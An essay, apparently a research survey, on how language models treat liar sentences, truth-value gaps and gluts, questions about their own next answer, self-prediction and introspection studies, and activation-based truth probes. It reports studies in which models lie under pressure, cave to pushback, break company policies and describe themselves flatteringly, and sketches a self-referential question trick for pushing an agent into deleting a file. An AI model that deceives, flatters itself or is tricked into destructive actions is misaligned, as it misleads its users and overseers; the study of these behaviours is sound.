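|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Large | 0.633 | 0.699 | 59% |
| GPQA | Small | 0.559 | 0.608 | 50% |
| SimpleQA | Large | 0.657 | 0.736 | 58% |
| SimpleQA | Small | 0.570 | 0.624 | 50% |

Asking two questions raised the scores by about 0.06 on average, but took roughly twice as much time and text. The comparison favours the two-question method, because its scores leave out every statement with the outcome "neither" or "both". If those statements were harder than the rest, leaving them out would raise the score of any method. A fairer comparison would let the one-question method skip the same number of statements.

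These benchmarks contain factual questions, not paradoxes. Each statement in the test counted as either true or false, so results of "neither" and "both" reflect the model rather than the statement. The large models produced "both" for about 30% of the statements and "neither" for about 11%. Reading these results as truth-value gluts and gaps would mean that many ordinary statements about science and trivia are both true and false, or neither.

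The outcomes also depended on the model's developer. With one type of prompt on SimpleQA, the GPT models produced "both" for 59% of statements and "neither" for about 0.1%, while the Claude models produced "both" for 20% and "neither" for 30%. Since the statements were the same, much of the difference must come from how readily each model labels a statement as one it can verify or refute. This type of prompt also produced "both" considerably more often than prompts did on average.

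Even a sensible "neither" can be hard to interpret. Allen and colleagues give the example "America was discovered in 1492", which a model could neither verify nor refute. They describe this as incompleteness in the model's knowledge, but its explanations included the relevant facts, mentioning the indigenous peoples and Norse explorers who arrived earlier. The difficulty was that "discovered" can mean "discovered by anyone" or "discovered from a European point of view", so this "neither" is closer to "more than one answer fits" than to "I don't know".

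Allen and colleagues built the method to let a program reason with a model's answers even when they conflict. Nuel Belnap, who co-developed the revision theory of truth, had described such a machine in the 1970s. The program uses a logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything, as in Priest's LP, but statements can also be neither true nor false. It stores the model's first verdict on each basic statement so that the verdict can't change partway through a proof. Allen and colleagues proved that the logic's rules remain sound and complete with these verdicts, though this doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are correct.

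They ran the program on 228 statements about medicines, from which it inferred 712 more. It found 92 gluts, including an inference that opioids are not addictive. The method is useful for finding errors, but these gluts are not true contradictions in Priest's sense. Opioids are addictive, and the rules that implied otherwise were wrong.

Bilateral questioning could give different results for the liar sentence. A model asked to refute it may derive a contradiction from assuming it is true and answer "REFUTED". When asked to verify it, the same model may derive a contradiction from assuming it is false and answer "VERIFIED", so the combined outcome would be "both". But if the model also derives a contradiction from the opposite assumption in each case, it may answer that it can neither verify nor refute the sentence. The outcome could depend more on how far the model's reasoning goes than on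 whether it tends to treat such sentences as gaps or gluts.

### Sentences about mixed groups

*Neither True nor False* tests for gaps most directly. It uses sentences such as "The hearts were red", said of five hearts of which only three are red. Some linguists explain the gap as a failed presupposition, because the sentence takes for granted that the hearts are either all red or all not red. Others use supervaluations, as for vague words, because the sentence is true if "the hearts" means "some of the hearts" and false if it means "all of the hearts". The test is therefore relevant to both kinds of gap, though it doesn't include the king of France or borderline cases of "tall".

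The dataset has 100 scenarios with ten versions of each. The models read a short description and answered "True", "False" or "Neither", which the prompt explained as "neither clearly true nor clearly false". The description gives all the relevant facts, so a model can't answer "Neither" out of ignorance.

| Sentence, when three of five hearts are red | Expected answer | How the seven models answered |
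|---|---|---|
| "The hearts were red" | Neither | "Neither" in 40% of cases |
| "The hearts weren't red" | Neither | "Neither" in 8% of cases, "False" in 84% |
| "All the hearts were red" | False | Right in at least 96% of cases for every model |
| "Not all the hearts were red" | True | Right in at least 99% of cases for every model |

No model answered "Neither" to both of the first two sentences in more than 15% of scenarios, although the last two rows show that the models understood the descriptions. They seldom used "Neither" where it didn't belong. It made up at most 1.4% of answers in any of the eight groups of control sentences, compared with 40% for sentences like the first. Random use wouldn't produce this difference, so the models had some sensitivity to the gap, but they mostly lost it when the sentence contained "not".

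Their explanations suggest why. When the models reasoned step by step and called the first kind of sentence false, they restated it with a word like "all" in 92% of their explanations. For the negated sentence, they used a word like "none" in 48%. "All the hearts were red" and "None of the hearts were red" are both false of a mixed group, so answering "False" to both isn't a contradiction.

People also reject both sentences if they can only accept or reject them, as 23 of 25 adults did in an earlier experiment. But given a third option, adults often judge both to be neither completely true nor completely false. A test with only two options would have made the models' answers seem more like people's than they were.

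Changing the instructions didn't reliably help:

| Instructions | "Neither" to both sentences | "False" to both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 5% | 38% |
| Prompt that states the rule about mixed groups | 11% | 53% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1% | 55% |
| Listing each member of the group first | 14% | 32% |

Most of the improvement in the second row came from one model, Yi-1.5-9B, which went from 1% to 56%. Llama 3.1 8B got worse. It answered "False" to both sentences in 54% of scenarios at first, and in 99% after being told that both are "neither true nor false". Perhaps it responded only to the "not true" part of that description. Listing the members helped several models a little but made Llama and DeepSeek much less accurate on simple control sentences.

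All seven models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and were at least two years old when the study appeared in October 2026, so the leading models may not make the same mistakes. Step-by-step reasoning may help if a model considers several readings of a sentence instead of settling on "all".

### Scoring truth, falsity and indeterminacy separately

In another group of studies, researchers ask models for three numbers instead of a label. The idea comes from neutrosophic logic, which the mathematician Florentin Smarandache introduced in the 1990s. The logic assigns a sentence degrees of truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Each is between 0 and 1, and they don't have to sum to 1.

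In principle, these scores could separate gaps from gluts. A sentence with the lowest score for both truth and falsity would look like a gap, and one with the highest score for both would look like a glut.

In *Breaking the Chains of Probability*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) asked four older GPT models to score five sentences, five times each. In 66% of cases the scores summed to more than 1, which they call "hyper-truth".

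| Sentence | Mean truth | Mean indeterminacy | Mean falsity | Sum above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that it is both right and wrong to lie to save an innocent life | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.470 | 95% |
| "It will rain in New York tomorrow" | 0.450 | 0.475 | 0.305 | 70% |
| "John is 1.75 meters tall, therefore John is tall" | 0.562 | 0.345 | 0.242 | 60% |
| "The number of stars in the universe is even" | 0.160 | 0.865 | 0.280 | 55% |
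| "This sentence is false" | 0.120 | 0.865 | 0.370 | 50% |

They had predicted high sums specifically for paradoxes and ethical contradictions. The ethical sentence fits this prediction, but the liar had the lowest rate of the five, lower even than a forecast of rain, which nobody would call both true and false. The liar's mean scores are also close to those for the number of stars, so they barely distinguish a paradox from an unknown fact.

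The sentence about John is a poor test of vagueness because it contains the word "therefore". A model could give it a low score because the conclusion doesn't follow, regardless of how the model handles borderline cases.

The three scales overlap, so a sum above 1 isn't evidence of a contradiction. Before a fair coin toss, for example, we might reasonably score the sentence "It will land heads" 0.5 for truth, 0.5 for falsity and 1 for indeterminacy, since the outcome is completely uncertain. These scores sum to 2, but the toss isn't paradoxical. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache accept that the high sums arise partly because the prompt allows them, and they don't claim to have measured a hidden state of the model.

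*Breaking the Chains of Probability* also compared these scores with those from a prompt that required the three numbers to sum to 1. The two sets of falsity scores were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so the falsity score depends heavily on how the question is asked.

Mason (2026), in *From Scalars to Tensors*, ran a similar experiment with the same five sentences and newer models from five companies. The sum was above 1 in 84% of cases. The most interesting result is how each model scored the liar over five attempts:

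| Model | Truth | Indeterminacy | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (four of five attempts) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alternated between Claude's scores and Llama's | | |

Llama's and Mistral's scores for the liar look like a truth-value gap, in which a sentence is neither true nor false. Claude's scores for the liar are the same as the ones we gave the coin toss. None of these patterns is what we would expect from a glut theorist, who would give the liar 1 for both truth and falsity.

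The apparent gap may not be real, however, because Mistral usually gave the same scores, 0, 1 and 0, to "The number of stars in the universe is even". The scores alone don't distinguish a sentence that has no truth value from one whose truth value nobody knows.

Mason therefore also asked the models to describe what they could not evaluate and why. Mistral mentioned self-reference for the liar sentence, and for the sentence about the stars it mentioned that nobody can find out the exact number. For each of the five models, the descriptions for these two sentences shared less than 10% of their words. Mason concludes that the models distinguish paradox from ignorance, but that the scores can't show this distinction.

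The small overlap is weak evidence for this, since a reply about stars would use different words from a reply about a sentence anyway. Comparing the liar paradox with a differently worded paradox, and with an unknown fact about a sentence, would be a better test.

Mason's other checks are more convincing. Mean indeterminacy fell from 0.74 on the original sentences to 0.03 on obvious truths such as "2+2=4", so the models weren't just reporting uncertainty because the prompt asked about it. Mason also removed the scores and asked three of the models what made each sentence hard to judge. Their answers again included self-reference and the limits of having only two truth values. These models can explain what is unusual about the liar when asked in plain words, but they could be repeating explanations from textbooks and websites in their training data.

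### Where the high scores come from

Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez (2026), in *(T, I, N, F) Neutrosophic Weak and Strong Paraconsistency*, then added a fourth score and used sums of scores to define stronger and weaker grades of paraconsistency. *Is the Ladder Measurable?* (2026) tested whether these grades measure anything. It began with eight statements, then used 110 statements and six families of leading models, which gave 1,980 responses. Every main figure from the first test changed with the larger set.

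For the strongest grade, a statement's truth and falsity scores must add up to more than 1. Models gave such scores to 22% of the ethical conflicts and about 5% of the other statements, but the difference between ethical conflicts and logical paradoxes could be due to chance. High scores for both truth and falsity may therefore mean only that there are arguments for and against a statement.

The grades are also sensitive to the exact cutoff. The strongest grade requires the truth and falsity scores to total more than 1, and none of the reference statements in the study reached it. If the rule had said "at least 1", 78% would have. This is a serious problem for the grade, because any sentence scored 1 for truth and 0 for falsity totals exactly 1.

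The study then removed parts of the prompt. Removing the statement that scores need not sum to 1 made little difference, but removing the neutrosophic framing made the pattern disappear. The high scores therefore depend on asking models to use this framework, and they can't show that a model would treat a sentence as a gap or a glut when asked about it in ordinary language.

In *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence*, Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache (2026) found a similar problem inside a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a model's activations tend to produce. With it, they measured how strongly the activations pointed to words of support ("true"), refutation ("false") and hedging ("maybe").

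Refutation words surged when two sources in the prompt disagreed, but the surge mostly remained when the researchers kept the wording and made the second source agree. A prompt ending "Therefore, the claim that ... is" is normally completed with a word like "true" or "false", whatever the evidence. The model also hedged just as strongly about a user's true beliefs as about false ones in the same wording, so the hedging didn't show that it was uncertain about the false beliefs. The researchers concluded that their three main findings were "largely artifacts of prompt grammar".

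One result held up with the wording fixed. In 18 of 20 cases, the balance between refutation and support words showed whether the second source disagreed, and in 17 of 20 it showed whether the source agreed. This indicates which way the model leans, but not whether it can recognise a gap. The controls also concern activations rather than the scores that models write out, so they don't directly explain the 66% figure. The prompt changes in *Is the Ladder Measurable?* are more relevant to that figure.

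Much of this research comes from one small group and appears in *Neutrosophic Sets and Systems*, a journal devoted to the theory. Mason works outside the group but used its sentences and scoring system. The group deserves credit for publishing controls that overturned its own findings. Smarandache and Leyva-Vázquez also write that their claims need support from outside the neutrosophic community before they can count as established.

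### Recognition or a learned phrase?

The evidence doesn't yet show that a model which calls the liar sentence "neither true nor false" has recognised a truth-value gap. The liar is so famous that the model could have learned the phrase along with the sentence. The small models showed some sensitivity to gaps on the less famous mixed-group sentences, but not enough to handle negation.

A better test would keep a sentence the same and change the facts, so that the model can't choose its answer from the wording alone. For example, we could invent a country called Norland:

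| What the model is told | "The king of Norland is bald" | "The king of Norland is not bald" |
|---|---|---|
| Norland has a king, who has no hair | True | False |
| Norland has a king, who has long hair | False | True |
| Norland is a republic and has no king | Neither | Neither |
| Norland has a king, and nothing is known about his hair | Unknown | Unknown |

A model that has only learned to associate bald kings with "neither" would give that answer in every row. A model that uses "neither" for any kind of doubt would confuse the last two rows. We could also ask whether learning more about the king's hair would settle the question. It would do so only in the last row. A follower of Russell would answer "false" to the first sentence when Norland has no king, so the test should accept that answer if the model's other replies are consistent with it.

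The same approach works for paradoxes. We could give a model the sentence "It is raining, and this sentence is false" and tell it that it is not raining, that it is raining, or nothing about the weather. A model that recognises the paradox should reply differently in each case, while a model that only reacts to the phrase "this sentence is false" would treat all three alike.

The test should offer "neither" and "unknown" as separate answers, and vary their order and wording. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes a bias in models' yes-or-no moral judgments to these details rather than to changes in the judgments. Researchers could also look for a third category in a model's activations, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) do in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They would need the same controls, since wording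 can also affect a probe's results.

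## Can a model answer truthfully about its own next answer?

In every example so far, the facts were settled before the model replied. A self-predicting statement is about the model's next reply, so that reply makes the statement true or false. A model can truthfully answer "Will you answer yes to this question?" with either yes or no, but neither answer is truthful for "Will you answer no to this question?"

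### Which replies are truthful

| Reply | "Will you answer yes to this question?" | "Will you answer no to this question?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Truthful, because the model did answer yes | Untruthful, because the model didn't answer no |
| "No" | Truthful, because the model didn't answer yes | Untruthful, because the model did answer no |
| "Neither yes nor no would be truthful" | Untruthful, because either would have been | Truthful |

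Let y be 1 if the model says yes and 0 if it says no. To answer "Will you answer yes?" truthfully, the model needs a value of y that satisfies y = y, the truth-teller's equation. Both values do, so either answer is truthful. For "Will you answer no?", the equation is the liar's, y = 1 − y, which has no solution, so the model can't truthfully say yes or no.

Even so, "Your next answer will be no" is not a liar sentence. A liar sentence can't consistently be either true or false, but the truth value of this one depends on what the model says next. It is false if the model says yes and true if the model says no, so the model can't answer truthfully if it is limited to those two words. If it can instead reply "Neither yes nor no would be truthful", the user's statement is false. The T-schema holds in all three cases, so we don't need a truth-value gap or glut to describe them.

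How the model can answer truthfully depends partly on what counts as answering no. "That prediction is wrong" denies the user's statement without using the word "no", so it is truthful if only the word counts. If any denial counts, this reply is false for the same reason that "no" is, and the model has to explain the problem without denying the prediction. It can still call the prediction false one turn later, when the reply it was about is already in the conversation.

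Buridan described a similar trap. Plato guards a bridge and promises to let Socrates cross if the first thing he says is true, and to throw him into the water if it is false. Socrates says, "You will throw me into the water." If Plato throws him in, Socrates spoke truly and should have crossed. If Plato lets him cross, Socrates spoke falsely and should have been thrown in. Socrates's sentence is an ordinary prediction, which Plato can make true or false as he likes, but he breaks his promise either way. An instruction to answer every question truthfully with yes or no can be impossible for a model to follow for the same reason.

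Raymond Smullyan, who wrote the knights-and-knaves puzzles, showed how a question about its own answer can force someone to act. Suppose you accept a million dollars for promising to answer one yes-or-no question truthfully. Smullyan then asks whether you will either answer no or pay him two million dollars. If you say no, you make the first half true, so the truthful answer was yes. If you say yes, the first half is false, so your answer is truthful only if you pay. A user could try the same trick on a model that can take actions, by asking whether it will either answer no or delete a certain file. The trick works only if the model has to say yes or no, because a model that can explain the question instead doesn't have to delete the file.

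### When the answer is random

A model's reply can vary from one draw to the next, so it might say "no" on some draws and "yes" on the rest. This doesn't help with "Will you answer no to this question?", because both answers are untruthful, whatever the probability of each.

Perhaps we should ask about the model's tendency instead of a single draw. The correct answer to "Would you answer no to this question more often than yes?" depends only on q, so it is the same for every draw.

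| Chance of "no" (q) | Correct answer | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No | Never |
| 30% | No | 30% of the time |
| 50% | No | 50% of the time |
| 70% | Yes | 30% of the time |
| 100% | Yes | Never |

If q is above one half, the correct answer is "yes", and if q is below one half, it is "no". In both cases the model gives the correct answer less than half the time. At exactly one half, "no" isn't more frequent than "yes", so "no" is correct, and the model says it half the time, which is the best it can do. At a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, the model gives the same answer every time and is always wrong.

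The opposite question, "Would you answer yes to this question more often than no?", is easy to answer truthfully. A model that always says yes is right, and so is one that always says no.

We can remove the difficulty by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how often it would say no to the troublesome question. An answer like "About 30% of the time" can be true, because the report and the answers it describes are different outputs. Whether a model can answer such questions accurately is an empirical question.

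### What writing out reasoning changes

A model that is allowed to reason before answering "Will you answer no to this question?" can work through both replies and find that neither is truthful. This is useful if it can then reply in its own words, but if it must still answer yes or no, it learns only that its answer will be untruthful. Reasoning doesn't remove the 50% limit either, because that limit applies to how often the model answers "no" overall, however it arrives at each answer.

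Reasoning makes the last word easier to predict. Once a model has written "so I will say yes", it will almost certainly say yes, and anyone who reads the text can predict that. Most of the randomness is then in the reasoning rather than in the last word.

A model may also choose differently after reasoning, which changes what it has to predict. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether models can predict this change. They gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas with two options and measured how often it chose each one after reasoning. Then they turned reasoning off and asked it either to choose or to predict what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions were much closer to the reasoned choices than the immediate choices were.

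So GPT-5.2 had some information about where its reasoning would lead. But the request for a forecast may simply have prompted a more careful answer. Naphade and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that it spread its attention more widely over the text when forecasting, which they think leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If more careful analysis explains GPT-5.2's forecasts, another good model might forecast its choices just as well.

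### Forty-nine answers to the easy question

In 2026, Opper's *あなたはこの質問にはいと答えますか?* ("Will you answer yes to this question?") put the easy question in its title to many models, which had to vote "Yes" or "No". Of the 49 votes, 36 were "Yes" and 13 were "No". Both answers are truthful, so we need the models' explanations to tell which of them understood the question.

| Vote | What the explanation said about "no" | Replies |
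|---|---|---|
| Yes | Wrongly called it contradictory | 12 |
| Yes | Recognised that both answers work | 8 |
| Yes | Neither of these | 16 |
| No | Recognised that both answers work | 4 or 5 |
| No | Something else | 8 or 9 |

The counts required some judgement because several explanations are muddled. GPT-5.2's is the borderline case among the no votes. About a quarter of the replies recognised that both answers work, and about as many yes voters ruled out "no" by mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, called "no" a contradiction because it would mean declining to answer yes "yet I would be providing an answer". This is a mistake because "no" is also an answer, and it would have been true.

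Many of the other 16 yes voters checked that "yes" was consistent but didn't check "no". Similarly, some models in Opper's other poll ruled out "true" and called the liar false without checking "false". A few yes voters barely engaged with the logic. GPT-4o Mini, for instance, voted yes because this "allows for constructive dialogue". Two of the no voters called "no" both contradictory and accurate in the same explanation.

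Grok 4 made the most original argument. It had to output structured data containing the letter A or B, so its output would not contain the Japanese word for yes whichever way it voted. If "answer yes" means using that word, "No" was the only truthful vote. The same ambiguity between a word and its meaning affects the solution to the harder question.

Opper's heading gives 50 models, but there are 49 votes under 44 different names. "Claude Opus 4" appears four times, with one yes and three noes, and "Claude Sonnet 4" appears three times, with three noes. The duplicates could be different versions under a shortened name, or repeated runs of one model. These two names account for six of the 13 no votes, and without them the result would be 35 yes to 7 no. Like Opper's other polls, this one ran only once, with a fixed set of options. Asking "Will you answer no to this question?" and offering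 "Neither would be truthful" as a third choice would be more revealing.

### Training a model to predict itself

Answering Opper's question took no foresight, because each reply made itself true. A model does need foresight to predict how it would answer another question, asked separately. The prediction can't affect that answer, and we can check it by asking the model the other question.

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind on models that are now several generations old. A typical question began "Suppose you were asked the following", gave a prompt such as an unfinished sentence, and asked for the second character of the model's response. Other questions asked whether the response would be an even number, or whether it would favour the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked for a property of the response because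 a model could predict the whole response by ignoring the preamble and answering the prompt. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of prompts it had not seen. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

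The model may have improved only by learning some patterns in its behaviour that any observer could learn. To check this, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

| Whose behaviour | Predicting itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior much less accurately than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was the more capable model. The gap remained with more training examples, as GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35%. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models had privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

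Further evidence comes from how well models predict the probabilities of their own answers. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. Training Llama on facts about its own answers reduced its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts, had an average error of 21.3 points when predicting Llama's probabilities. Llama improved even though the training examples contained only each model's most likely response and no probabilities.

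The other experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

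Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report its second letter, "u". This would explain why the method failed on long outputs, since a model can hardly compose a whole story in the pass that produces one word. The models couldn't beat the simple guessing strategy when asked for the main character's name in a story they would write, or for the length of a response.

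The advantage also disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would abandon its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

### Would a near-copy do just as well?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data, design and behavior. Llama may predict its own answers best because no other model in the experiment resembles it as closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised this objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* and tested 21 open models, accounting for the similarity between them.

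The study measured each model's preferences directly, by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and also by asking the model which sentence is better English. If models can introspect, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

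The replies showed no such preference for the model's own probabilities. A model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than similarity alone would predict. The match was weak overall, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 even within a single model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, had the same result, even when the text was a string of random words and the models had no right answer to agree on.

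This weakens the case for privileged access but doesn't refute the results from 2024. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, and Binder's models were poor at it too before training. The missing comparison is with a near-copy of Llama trained on the same facts about Llama. If the near-copy predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama does, it might be simulating itself, which would work because the two models respond alike. In that case both models would be using their own internal processing, but neither would have information that the other couldn't work out.

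*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. A model that infers its sampling temperature by reading its own text fails, because anybody could do the same. Predicting the second character of a short response probably fails too. An outsider with access to the model can run the prompt and read the result, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction and is far more reliable.

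### Modelling oneself and observing oneself

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) distinguishes two abilities that people in this dispute tend to conflate. Self-modelling is knowing facts such as "If I saw this prompt, I would respond in that way", while introspection is access to one's own current internal states. Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. But Lindsey thinks neither this advantage nor the results of Song and colleagues show that a model is aware of its own processing.

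Lindsey counts a model's report about its own state as introspective only if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it by reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own, rather than just putting the state into words. If we stimulate the activations that make a model say "love" and it completes "I am thinking about" with "love", the report meets at most the first three conditions.

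To test for introspection in this sense, Lindsey added activation patterns for particular concepts to Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected thought and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Lindsey asked Claude for a word, inserted an unrelated one such as "bread" as its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally said it was an accident. When Lindsey had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the inserted reply, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional. Adding the pattern afterwards had no such effect. The model apparently used a record of what it had been about to say, and it would need the same kind of information to predict its next answer.

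Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They agree that a model can gain privileged access by simulating itself, but point out that this requires no representation of its own states, because the model does what it would have done anyway and reports the result. They also question whether models that detect an injected thought are observing themselves, since a simple check for unusually large activations would detect it too.

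In a further condition, Singh and colleagues used prompts to steer four open models toward a concept, without injecting anything into their activations. The models often reported an injection anyway, even when explicitly told to distinguish prompting from injection. They seem to have detected that something was odd, but not what. Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders have no access to those models' activations.

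### The tests of 2026

A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the results on privileged access mixed, and this year's experiments are mixed too. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence for it. They asked models for a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of a response they had yet to write, and no model scored above about 60%. Across this and three other tasks, models predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them, by a margin that chance would produce about 2% of the time. The comparison doesn't control for similarity, so Song's objection applies to it.

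Naphade and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to produce arbitrary first or second words in response to 500 questions, after which it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" But a model that has learned to begin with a certain word may begin this answer with it too, which makes the forecast correct in the same way as a "yes" in Opper's poll.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped other models predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model in a different family did, even when the outside model was stronger. Reasoning models might have this advantage because they have seen their own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering, had it too.

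Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The task was to predict whether a change to the prompt would change what a model does. For instance, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 attempts when two of the variables were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Training on thousands of such experiments made models much better at predicting these effects in their own behaviour. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. This agrees with the earlier result on "Are you sure?", where the outside model did no worse.

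*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the broadest test here, and the only one to include several leading models of 2026. Blandfort and Pawar measured how models behave in nine evaluations, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's policies. They then asked the models to predict how often they would do these things in different situations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the behaviour perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all.

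| Who predicts, and about whom | Information given | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

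Models predicted their own behaviour no less accurately when the question didn't refer to them, and other models' statements about themselves were a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own statements. The models evidently apply a decent general knowledge of how AI assistants behave to themselves. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear advantage over smaller models in self-knowledge, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small one. The only consistent effect of the word "you" was to make predictions more flattering. When models predicted harmful behaviour from a description, they gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

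Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation that would reconcile much of this with the 2024 results. A model can compute what determines the second character of a short response in the same pass that produces its prediction. But how often it lies under pressure depends on its behavior across thousands of different conversations, and no single pass contains that information. At best, training could teach the model to recall the rate as a stored fact.

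*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) suggests that this claim is slightly too strong. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden preferences. One, Gregor Samsa, was shopping for a washing machine and might care a lot about noise and little about price. The training never stated the preferences or asked the model to describe them. At an early stage, the model's choices already fitted the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions hardly matched its own choices (0.25). After further training on choices alone, the second correlation rose to 0.83, so the model had become able to describe a tendency that spans many decisions.

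With the change, information about the preferences moved to earlier layers of the model, where the parts that put things into words could perhaps use it. In accurate models, choosing and describing also shared more components, with a similarity score of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in inaccurate ones. A measure like this could one day help us judge self-reports that we can't check against behaviour, but so far the evidence comes from preferences that the researchers planted. When trained in the ordinary way, smaller Qwen models learned to make the choices but not to describe them.

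### A moving target

Training a model to predict itself creates what Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem. They trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour, and the models learned to predict that behaviour in narrow ways. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described them as they had been before. As with the liar, we need a fixed point, in this case a model whose predictions match its own behaviour after training, but each round of training changes both the predictions and the behaviour.

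Training a model can change the correct answers to questions about it, so Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, reads the correct answer from the model's current calculations each time instead of storing it. The questions are about internal facts, such as which word the model ranked third most likely at a certain point in the conversation, or what probability it gave the word that came next. Small open models learned most of these tasks without losing much of their general ability. When training had changed the correct answer, they mostly gave the new one, which they couldn't have done by memorizing the old one.

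Some models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Geiping trained such models to report which expert ranked highest. When two experts were almost tied, tiny rounding differences between runs could decide which ranked higher. The models usually named one of the two, but they were guessing which.

Geiping requires that the reported state exist independently of the report. The model's earlier word predictions meet this condition, since asking about them doesn't change them. The answer to "Will you answer no to this question?" doesn't meet it, and if we trained a model on this question, the correct label would flip as soon as the model learned it.

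## Can a truth detector inside a model handle sentences about truth?

A model that has to answer yes or no can't truthfully answer "Will you answer no to this question?" Researchers who distrust a model's answers can read its activations with a probe instead, but a sentence about the probe's output can create the same problem. Most truth probes have only two possible outputs, so they have to label the liar sentence either true or false.

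### Finding a truth direction

The simplest method needs a set of statements that we already know to be true or false. We run each statement through the model and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last token. Then we average the activations of the true statements, do the same for the false ones, and subtract:

direction = average of true statements − average of false statements

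To score a new statement, we multiply each of its activations by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the results. The statement counts as true if its score is above a threshold, which Bae set midway between the two groups.

Suppose a model had only two activations. If the true statements average (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The two averages score 6 and 2, so the threshold is 4. A liar sentence with activations (2.5, 40) would score 5 and count as true, even though its second activation is far from the average of either group. The score ignores the second activation because its average is the same for true and false statements. A layer of a real model has thousands of activations, so a sentence can be unusual in many ways that don't affect its score.

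### A loss that favours a verdict

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to get a truth direction without labelling any statements as true or false. Their method takes a question with two opposite answers and makes two copies, each with one of the answers attached. A probe gives the copies probabilities p and q of being correct. Training looks for a direction that makes the following loss as small as possible, on average, over all the questions:

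(p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first term, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. On its own, it would let the probe give every answer a probability of 0.5. The second term, the confidence term, penalises this.

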